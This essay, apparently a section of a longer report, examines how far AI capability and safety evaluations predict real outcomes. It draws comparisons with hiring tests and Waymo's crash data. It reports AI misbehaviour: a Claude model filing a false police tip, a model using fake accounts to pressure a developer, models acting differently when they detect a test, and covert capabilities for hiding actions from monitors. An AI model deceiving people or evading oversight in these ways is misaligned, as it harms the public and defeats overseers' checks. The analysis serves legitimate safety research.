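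Anthropic concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. Claude's longest turns nearly doubled between October 2025 and January 2026, from under 25 minutes to over 45, and they grew smoothly rather than jumping with each new model release. Experienced users also let Claude act without approving each step in over 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for new users. These patterns are consistent with growing trust, but they don't show that the extra autonomy went well. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A long turn can be a bad sign, since 17% of interruptions happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

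Turn length indicates how much work people delegate but doesn't show whether that work succeeds. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) estimates success in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. Claude read each transcript, judged whether the user had achieved their goal, and looked for hard evidence such as passing tests, committed code or the user's confirmation. It found both success and hard evidence of it in 15% of sessions with users it rated as novices, compared with 28% to 33% for users it rated as intermediate or above.

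Any success rate in these records therefore partly reflects the user's skill and how readily the user acknowledges success. Managers had the highest rate of verified success in sessions that produced code, and Anthropic suspects this is partly because they are more likely to say when they got what they asked for. Claude also rated users' expertise from the same transcripts, so a smooth session may have made the user look more expert. Anthropic could not see whether anyone went on to use the code.

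### Waymo's crash record

Driverless cars have far better outcome data. A crash is easier to recognise than a badly designed program, and US regulators require companies to report crashes. Waymo also publishes its mileage. Through June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. They had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% lower than the rate of 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. The comparison adjusts for where in each city the cars drove and for the 32% of human injury crashes that go unreported.

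An independent study by IIHS, a research institute funded by insurers, supports the result. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covered about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024 and found 81% fewer injury crashes.

The reported reduction in injury crashes depends on the human drivers as well as the cars. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco but only 65% fewer in Los Angeles. Its own crash rates in the two cities are similar, at 0.67 and 0.86 per million miles. Human drivers' rates are 6.71 and 2.49, so most of the difference between the reductions comes from San Francisco's drivers or streets.

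These figures exclude freeways. Waymo began carrying passengers on California's freeways in November 2025 and had too few freeway miles for a separate comparison, so its human benchmark covers only surface streets. On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on a freeway near Burlingame, California. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic in San Francisco. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that California then barred the company's driverless cars from freeways, and Waymo paused freeway rides in its other markets.

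Adding freeway miles to the crash record would not have exposed the problem because, according to Waymo, these incidents involved no collisions or injuries. A crash rate is an incomplete measure here because it leaves out dangerous driving that does not lead to a crash.

Even when a rare condition causes crashes, a strong average can hide it. Suppose that one mile in every 10,000 involves some unusual hazard, and that Waymo's cars have injury crashes there at 100 times the average human rate. Over 271 million miles, that would add about ten crashes to Waymo's roughly 180, and the overall reduction compared with human drivers would fall from 82% to 81%. A passenger could reasonably rely on the average for an ordinary trip across town, but a regulator deciding whether to allow the cars near road workers needs separate data on how they drive there.

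The same difficulty applies to very serious outcomes. Waymo says it hasn't driven enough miles to tell whether its cars have fewer fatal crashes than people do, though it reports 95% fewer crashes that cause serious injury or death.

Failures in rare conditions also tend to come in groups. The Washington Times (2026) lists 13 earlier cases of cars entering construction zones: one in Phoenix on 11 April, five more there on 19 April, and seven in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May. Cars running similar software are likely to make the same mistake at the same closure, so the 13 cases may be closer to three independent pieces of evidence. A single closure that the software misreads can therefore also endanger workers many times in one day.

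Waymo had tried to fix the fault, which, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, meant that its cars might fail to recognise a construction zone, or enter it because they gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. Waymo paused freeway rides in May and brought them back gradually from late July, but its cars kept entering closures. The company checks each software release against its own criteria before using it on the road, so the revised software presumably passed tests that didn't predict how it would behave in November. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that the November recalls covered all 4,488 of Waymo's driverless vehicles.

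Frequent software updates cause another problem. Waymo pools crashes across software versions because splitting them up would leave too little data on each. Bryan Reimer, an MIT researcher interviewed in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026), points out that today's cars may differ from the ones that drove many of the recorded miles. The record is therefore strong evidence about Waymo's past driving and somewhat weaker evidence about its latest release. It also covers only one company, and a researcher would need test scores and crash rates for many systems to find out whether a driving test predicts crashes.

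### Incident and misuse reports

Other driverless-car companies must report crashes too, but not how far they drive. IIHS counted 89 crashes involving Waymo's vehicles from 2021 to 2024 that a person would probably have reported to the police, compared with 50 for Cruise and 10 for Zoox. Without the other companies' mileage, nobody can tell whether Waymo also had the most crashes per mile.

Incident reports about AI models have the same weakness. In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during the company's evaluations and internal use. In one case that July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The report proves that the model could do this and, under those conditions, did. Calculating a rate would require knowing how many times Claude had been in a similar situation with access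 to a live website, and whether anyone had checked what it did each time.

It took two months for anyone to detect and report the false tip, a delay the police called "unacceptable". Such delays make new models look safer than they are. Suppose a model causes 10 incidents in its first month, 20 in its second and 40 in its third as more people use it, and each incident takes two months to become public. After three months, the public record would show only 10 of the 70 incidents.

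Records of misuse can also include events that weren't misuse. Anthropic had Claude rate the risk of nearly a million actions by its customers' agents. One of the groups rated riskiest consisted of attempts to plant hidden code that steals access keys. Anthropic believes many of these attempts were security tests, but it can't see enough of its customers' systems to be sure. To protect privacy, Anthropic also excludes any type of activity that involves only a few customers, so the published results could omit rare but serious misuse.

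### Which distortions favour the test

Some of these faults make a benchmark look like a worse predictor than it is, and others make it look better. Users' choice of tasks can do either. Suppose a weaker model succeeds on 80% of easy tasks and 40% of hard ones, and a stronger model succeeds on 90% and 60%. If easy tasks make up 90% of what users give the weaker model but only 40% of what they give the stronger one, the records will show overall success rates of 76% and 72%. The stronger model looks slightly worse, and a benchmark that ranked the two correctly appears to have failed.

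If skilled users prefer the models with the best benchmark scores, the error is in the opposite direction. Two equally good models might both achieve verified success in 15% of novices' sessions and 30% of other users' sessions. If novices account for half the sessions with the lower-scoring model but only a tenth of those with the higher-scoring one, the models' success rates will be 22.5% and 28.5%. The benchmark will then seem to predict a difference between the models that actually comes from their users.

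When people repair a model's failures, the recorded difference between models usually shrinks. If people fix half of all failures, two models' success rates of 60% and 80% become 80% and 90%. The gap halves, and with 100 jobs per model it falls from about three standard errors to two, which makes it easier to miss by chance. Repairs also make both models look more capable than they are on their own, which matters to anyone planning to use them without supervision.

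Unnoticed failures will weaken the link between benchmark scores and recorded performance if people miss them at random. They will strengthen it if the benchmark misses the same failures, which can happen when a project relies on automated tests much like the benchmark's. The link also becomes stronger when reviewers trust a model because of its benchmark scores and check its work less carefully.

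Developers put the strictest safeguards on the models that score highest on tests of dangerous skills, so those models may have fewer recorded misuses than weaker models with looser safeguards. The correlation between scores and recorded harm could then be zero or negative, even if the highest-scoring models would be the most dangerous without safeguards.

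## Dangerous-capability evaluations, where the outcome has not been observed

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI could enable or carry out severe harm, such as an attack with a biological weapon or a cyberattack on a power grid. Nobody can validate such a test the way an employer validates a hiring test, by checking whether scores correlate with later job performance. The relevant outcome is a catastrophe, and since no model has caused one yet, the outcome doesn't vary and a correlation can't be calculated.

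A clean record is weak evidence of safety. Suppose 20 models had each been used for a year without causing a catastrophe, and their risks were equal and independent. That record would still be compatible with a 14% risk per model per year.

### How a score becomes a safety decision

In the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, the leading AI companies agreed to set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable without safeguards. Anterola, Ball and colleagues compare these thresholds in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026). Google DeepMind defines its cyberattack threshold by outcome. A model crosses it if it helps attackers enough to add expected harm "at severe scale". OpenAI defines its "High" threshold by what the model can do, such as automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. The same model could therefore cross OpenAI's threshold without crossing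 Google DeepMind's. Anthropic put off setting a cyber threshold and then dropped the category in February 2026, though it still runs cyber tests.

Developers sometimes act on inconclusive tests, as several did with models they released in 2025. Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, although its tests had not shown that the model would help novices develop weapons.

Getting from a score to an estimate of harm takes several inferences. For cyberattacks, Anterola and colleagues use results from a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network. An evaluator has to infer from these how the model would do against a real company, whose staff may notice the intruder. The next question is how much uplift the model would give criminals who already have other tools. The last is how much extra damage would follow. Anterola and colleagues estimate the yearly harm from one type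 of attack as

expected harm = number of attempts × chance of success × harm per success.

The harm due to AI is the expected harm with AI minus the expected harm without it. If criminals make 1,000 attempts a year without AI, 2% succeed and each success costs $1 million, the expected harm is $20 million. If AI raises the number of attempts to 1,500 and the success rate to 3%, the expected harm rises to $45 million, so $25 million is due to AI. A capability test mainly helps estimate the success rate. The number of attempts depends more on who can get the model and what it costs to run, so Anterola and colleagues also multiply the harm by a factor for how the developer releases the model. The factor is highest when anyone can download the model and remove its safeguards.

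They describe their numbers as illustrative assumptions. Even the annual damage from cybercrime before AI is uncertain, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. For biological weapons, they concluded that the evidence was too thin to support any number.

### What psychologists do without outcome data

Employers often lack outcome data too, because a job is new or only a few people do it. Psychologists then begin with a job analysis, in which they watch and interview workers and list the tasks and skills that matter. The counterpart for dangerous capabilities is threat modelling, in which specialists list ways to cause severe harm with an AI and break each into steps.

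Threat modellers in cybersecurity have plenty of real cases to study. The FBI alone received 859,532 complaints of internet crime in 2024. Biological attacks are very rare, so specialists have to rely far more on imagination.

People who do a job can point out an important task that a job analysis leaves out, but a threat model has no such check. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), on the company's models as of July 2026, covers eight ways in which a misaligned model, one acting against its developers' intentions, could do severe harm. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) objects that dealing with these eight dangers shows little about unlisted ones, because Anthropic planned its defences with those eight in mind. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, write that an AI trained on unusual data, such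 as genomes, might spot biological threats that no specialist has thought of.

Psychologists give a test content validity by sampling the important tasks from a list. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to three steps that someone might take to obtain a hazardous DNA sequence. An AI agent has to design short fragments that a supplier could make, get past the screening that suppliers use to catch dangerous orders, and program a laboratory robot to join fragments. Liu and colleagues also tested the last step on a real robot with harmless DNA, and OpenAI's o4-mini-high wrote working programs in all three attempts. Three successes in three attempts are compatible with a true success rate as low as 29%, but few benchmarks have any laboratory check.

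ABC-Bench doesn't cover every step to a weapon. The simulated network attack covers a longer chain, but every attempt uses the same entry point, so the score doesn't measure whether the model could find a way in.

Under US hiring guidelines, an employer can't use content validity alone to defend a test of a trait such as judgement. Yet judgement is central to Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, which depends on whether a model could replace scarce expertise. Employers also can't rely on content validity to defend tests of skills that people will learn on the job. Barnett and Thiergart similarly point out that a model may pick up a missing skill from the material it is given during a task, so its failure on one step of a test doesn't show that it would fail in a longer project.

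Synthetic validity, which goes further, was developed by psychologists for employers with too few workers to run their own study. Suppose a small firm needs someone to keep the accounts and answer the phone, and larger studies elsewhere have shown that one test predicts bookkeeping performance and another predicts phone work. A psychologist can weight the two tests according to an analysis of the job and estimate how well the combination will predict performance at this firm, even though nobody there has taken either test.

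Liu and colleagues similarly recommend that a benchmark's tasks match the steps of a pathway, so that evaluators can estimate the chance of completing the whole pathway. However, the small firm can borrow a validity coefficient for each part of the job, whereas an evaluator has only a score for most steps towards a biological weapon.

Combining the steps is also harder than combining parts of an office job, because an attack may fail if any step fails. Anterola and colleagues therefore multiply the steps' chances of success, each calculated assuming the earlier steps succeeded. If a project has ten steps and the AI succeeds at each 80% of the time, the chance of completing all ten is 11%. If the user can tell when a step has failed and retry it once, the same step scores give a 96% chance per step and a 66% chance for the whole project.

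A low score on one step doesn't necessarily limit the whole chain either. An attacker can enter a network by tricking an employee or by exploiting a software flaw. If each route works 30% of the time, independently of the other, at least one will work 51% of the time. A person may also be able to do the step that the AI can't.

Synthetic validity is more promising for cyberattacks than for biological weapons because evaluators can check more of the parts against real outcomes. They can test whether a software flaw works, and smaller attacks happen all the time, which gives them outcomes to study. Anthropic (2026) examined misuse of Claude between December 2025 and August 2026 and tried to judge how far AI had increased the speed, scale and depth of each attack, though only in the cases it detected. In biology, researchers can check individual skills with harmless materials, as the laboratory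 trial of novices did, but they can't check the last steps.

### How much a low score rules out

A hypothetical example shows how much the interpretation of a score depends on the test's validity, which nobody can measure. Suppose test scores and true capability are both normally distributed across models, and the correlation between them, r, is the test's validity. Suppose also that models become dangerous at one standard deviation above average capability, so about 16% of them are dangerous. Now suppose a model scores one standard deviation below average on the test.

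Its expected capability is r standard deviations below average, and its true capability varies around that point with a standard deviation of √(1 − r²). The danger line is therefore

(1 + r) / √(1 − r²)

of these smaller standard deviations above the expected value. If r is .70, the distance is 2.38 and the chance that the model is over the line is about 0.9%. If r is .33, the estimate for work samples in hiring, the distance is only 1.41 and the chance is about 8%.

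| Model's score (standard deviations from average) | Chance of being over the line, r = .33 | r = .70 | r = .90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 8% | 0.9% | Below 0.001% |
| 0 | 14% | 8% | 1% |
| +1 | 24% | 34% | 41% |
| +2 | 36% | 71% | 97% |

If a test has a validity of .33, a poor score only halves the 16% chance the developer would have assumed without any test. A validity of .70, far higher than any hiring test achieves, would reduce that chance to less than 1%.

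Whether 0.9% is low enough depends on how much worse it is to miss a dangerous model than to put unnecessary safeguards on a harmless one. If it is 1,000 times worse, safeguards are worth having whenever the chance of danger exceeds 0.1%, so even this model needs them.

A developer can allow for a poor test by setting the pass mark well below the danger line. If the test has a validity of .70, keeping the chance of danger at 1% for a model that just passes requires a pass mark 0.94 standard deviations below average, and about 17% of models would score low enough to pass. If the validity is .33, the pass mark has to be 3.6 standard deviations below average. Only about one model in 7,000 would pass, so the test would be almost useless for clearing models.

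The example favors the test by placing the average model a full standard deviation below the line. If models improve until the average one is on the line, a model that scores one standard deviation below the new average has a 16% chance of being dangerous if the test's validity is .70, and a 36% chance if it is .33. Capability also might not be normally distributed, and the chance that a low-scoring model is dangerous depends heavily on the shape of the distribution's upper end.

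The same arithmetic can be reassuring when models are weak. If danger began four standard deviations above average, a model with an average score on the poorer test would have about a one in 90,000 chance of being dangerous. Anthropic made a similar judgement about its 2025 models, which WDBO quotes the company as calling "well below the threshold" for meaningfully helping a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research. For current models, Anthropic says, "the evidence is no longer certain".

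### Why passing shows more than failing

When a model completes a hard task, evaluators know that it can, but a failure shows only that it failed with those instructions, those tools and that much time. Barnett and Thiergart argue that tests can establish a lower bound on what a model can do, but not an upper bound.

A failure is weaker evidence than a pass, but how much weaker depends on how reliably the test set-up brings out the skill. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has some dangerous skill. A model that has it would pass the test 60% of the time, because the set-up may not bring the skill out, and a model that lacks it would pass 2% of the time by luck. A pass raises the probability that the model has the skill from 50% to 97%, but a failure lowers it only to 29%. With a better set-up, in which a skilled model passes 95% of the time, a failure would lower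 the probability from 50% to 5%.

So a failure can be good evidence, provided the evaluators have reason to believe a capable model would have passed. That is hard to establish for a skill that no model is known to have. Repeating the test doesn't help if the problem is in the set-up, since a model without a necessary tool will fail every time.

A pass can mislead too, if the model found the answer online or remembered it from training. Human baselines also need careful interpretation. On ABC-Bench, every AI model beat the median expert on all three tasks, but the experts' average scores ranged from only .20 to .33. The experts were biologists with at least a year of relevant laboratory experience and two years of programming in Python. They worked without AI and had at most five hours per task. Nine to 13 people provided the baseline for each task. A specialist team with a month would be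 a more demanding comparison.

Tests also can't rule out dangerous capabilities once models pass them. The best models got perfect scores on two of the three ABC-Bench tasks. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's clearest evaluations no longer show gains in capability. METR's update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) likewise reports that capabilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

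When automated tests are no longer enough, developers turn to experts, and the samples become very small. MCNAIR reviewed the public evidence behind Anthropic's finding that Claude Mythos 5.1 could not replace the expertise needed for novel chemical or biological weapons. Most of that evidence came from evaluations with people, which may have involved fewer than ten experts. Only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. If 30% of all suitable experts would have found the model dangerously useful, a random panel of three would have a 34% chance of including none of them.

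According to hugobowne's summary *Section 2*, from February 2026 Anthropic put less emphasis on whether a test rules a threshold in or out and more on an overall assessment of risk. This is reasonable when no single test is enough to decide, but it makes the decision harder for outsiders to check, because they can't recalculate a judgement the way they can a score.

### Searching for a model's best performance

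A developer who wants to rule out danger needs to know a model's maximum performance. Elicitation is the search for that maximum through prompts, tools, computing time and further training. Evaluators have no way to know when they have reached it.

Barnett and Thiergart cite a 2024 example in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of the test cases for a common type of software flaw on the CyberSecEval 2 benchmark. Google's Project Naptime then gave the same model better tools and a better procedure for using them, and it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when allowed several attempts. An evaluator who had relied on the first result would have underestimated the model's success rate more than tenfold.

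A small difference in setup can change how well an AI performs. In the ABC-Bench experiment with a real robot, the AI did better than in simulation. Liu and colleagues suspect that in simulation it didn't always check its own work, although it had the software to do so. In the laboratory, a human assistant kept passing error messages back to it until the program ran.

A model's effective capability can rise after its release even if the developer doesn't change the model. Users build new tools around it and learn which instructions work. Computing gets cheaper, so they can let it try more approaches and check more of its answers. If the developer has published the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, users can also train it further for a particular purpose. A test result from the day of release shows what one team could get the model to do by then.

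How thoroughly evaluators must search for a model's capabilities depends on the threat. For misuse, they only need to bring out more of the model's abilities than attackers would. Barnett and Thiergart think this is possible in principle, because evaluators can use versions without safety training and train a model specifically for the dangerous task. Evaluators might outdo amateurs, but perhaps not a government with its own specialists, and they lose their advantage if someone steals the weights. If the model acts on its own, outdoing human attackers isn't enough, because the model may use abilities that no person managed to bring out.

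Evaluators can get some idea of how much they are missing by varying the effort they put in. If a model's score rises with each doubling of computing time, they have not reached its maximum. If the score levels off, more computing time probably won't help, but a new tool still might. Running more tests with the same tools adds little, for much the same reason that overlapping hiring tests add little.

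### When a model notices the test

Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often. This can change a test's result even when the model is not sandbagging. In a simulated company network, a model might realise that no real defenders are watching and so leave its tracks uncovered. Evaluators would then learn little about whether it could avoid detection, even though it was trying to do what they had asked.

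Refusals can have a similar effect. Liu and colleagues worded their screening task to conceal its harmful purpose, but Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 detected it and refused every time. Refusing is good behaviour from the public's point of view, but it leaves the evaluator with no score for three of the strongest models in the study. These models might still be able to do the task if someone got round their safeguards.

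Whether a model notices it is being tested matters most when evaluators want to know what it tends to do. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes an evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute in which the model put pressure on a real software developer. Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether this is because they were trained better or because they realise they are being evaluated. The scores are consistent with both explanations, but only better training would be a reason to expect good behaviour in use.

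In its risk report, Anthropic lists as a limitation that models may be aware of being tested more often than it believes. But it argues that this only partly undermines its assessment of whether the models are aligned with its intentions. thezvi thinks it could undermine the assessment much more, especially if a model really were dangerous, which is the case the assessment is meant to detect.

Evaluators can compare a model's results on an obviously artificial task with its results on a more realistic version. A large difference suggests that the test conditions affect the results, but a small one does not rule this out, because the model may have recognised both versions as tests.

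### Margins and early warnings

Developers can test for a precursor to a dangerous capability, an easier skill that they expect to appear first, and tighten safeguards when a model shows it. Early versions of Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's safety frameworks both included a buffer of this kind, so that the warning would come before the dangerous capability.

Testing for precursors suits evaluations that are better at showing a capability is present than showing it is absent. A precursor test can give a positive result while there is still time to act, so the developer doesn't need to prove that the final capability is absent. The test also needs to establish less, because a model that can't do the easy step is unlikely to manage the hard one, unless it can get round that step or has a different mix of skills from a person.

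Barnett and Thiergart object that nobody has shown that the precursor must come first. One advance in training could produce both skills at once. The gap could also be shorter than the time between tests. Suppose that the dangerous skill follows the precursor by six months on average, with a standard deviation of three months, and that a developer tests every three months. If the precursor is equally likely to appear at any point between two tests, the dangerous skill will arrive before the next test in about one case in 13. Testing more often would reduce that risk, but not the chance that both skills appear at once.

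These objections apply to relying on warnings alone, and Barnett and Thiergart themselves see evaluations as a way to identify the latest point at which a developer must act. A developer who adds safeguards at an early warning loses little if the warning was false. A developer who instead waits for proof of danger needs a test that can rule danger out.

An early-warning threshold is also useful only if people can agree on when a model has crossed it. In November 2026, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe through automating AI research. But METR thought it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Both can be true, since the threshold is supposed to come before the danger. But even reviewers with extensive access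 to unpublished data could not clearly tell whether the models had crossed it.

Anthropic has also changed what some thresholds cover. The one for novel weapons used to apply to AI that could "significantly help" people trying to make them, and now applies to AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce expertise. The Next Web reports that Anthropic says its models may give significant help but don't meet the new threshold. Changing a threshold after seeing a model's results raises the question of whether the results prompted the change. A change can be justified, for example by evidence that the old threshold was in the wrong place, and thezvi accepts this in principle. But thezvi thinks companies should need much stronger grounds when a model is about to cross the threshold.

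### METR's review of Anthropic's case

In October 2026, METR published an outside review of Anthropic's whole argument that, as of July, its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*).

Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low. They thought so mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because safeguards or alignment training would have prevented harm. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

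A conclusion that risk is low because models have limited capability depends on tests the models fail, which are the weaker kind of evidence. It will also stop holding as models improve. Anthropic's own argument relies on failed tests too. Its first claim is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do something harmful without monitors noticing. According to thezvi, the evidence is that the models do badly on tests such as reasoning without writing it down and hiding their actions. Anthropic acknowledges that several of its other claims would fail if this one were wrong.

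Better tools or more computing time could change those results, even if the models were not sandbagging. Still, hiding a long project from monitors requires several skills at once, and consistent failure across different tests is better evidence than failure on one. METR concluded that the risk was low but had little confidence in the methods, which seems a fair reading of that kind of evidence.

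Jurkovic and colleagues relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions, and Jurkovic and colleagues say that none of their conclusions changed during Anthropic's review of their work. They had no outcome data either, so they were using their own expert judgement to assess that of other experts.

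In its February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe through automating research, based partly on a survey of staff who used the model. METR (2026) reviewed the report and found the survey too small and its questions too coarse, and noted that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". On that evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It agreed because of its own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any important field, neither of which was available on the day of release.

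Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that no settled methods exist for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Good results on alignment benchmarks may mean only that training has taught the models to do well on them. Cotra therefore wants companies and outside investigators to publish far more of the underlying evidence, so that other scientists can check the reasoning. Publication wouldn't supply the missing criterion, but it would help people find errors like the miscounted survey answer and see which evaluators do careful work.

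### Where the comparison with hiring breaks down

A ranking is enough for most hiring decisions, but a safety decision depends on whether a particular model exceeds a danger threshold. Even a test that ranked models perfectly would not settle that, because setting the threshold requires outcome data or a threat model.

Testing mistakes also don't average out as hiring mistakes do for an employer who hires hundreds of people. A developer releases the same model in millions of sessions. If the test missed a dangerous skill, every copy has it, and good results from other models don't make up for the harm.

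Evaluators have some large advantages over psychologists, though, because they can run experiments on a model that no employer could run on a job applicant. They can give the model the same task 1,000 times, then change one tool or one sentence of the instructions and measure the effect. They can also test versions with and without safety training to see how much of a low score comes from refusals.

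Repeating a test many times makes its score more precise, but attackers can also make many attempts. If a model fails a task in 100 independent runs, its true success rate in that set-up is probably below 3%. It could still be one in 1,000, in which case an attacker who made 3,000 attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Making that many attempts can be practical when looking for software flaws, because a program can check each one and a failure wastes little time or money. A laboratory attempt may take weeks and use up scarce materials, so the same failure rate is more reassuring for some steps in biology than for many in cybersecurity.

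Attackers also choose which tasks to use a model for. An applicant who passes a bookkeeping test will do the bookkeeping the employer assigns, but an attacker can look for the one task on which a model is unexpectedly good. An average score over a fair sample of tasks, the standard for content validity, will underestimate that danger. To find it, evaluators have to search for the model's strongest results as an attacker would, and report them separately from the average.
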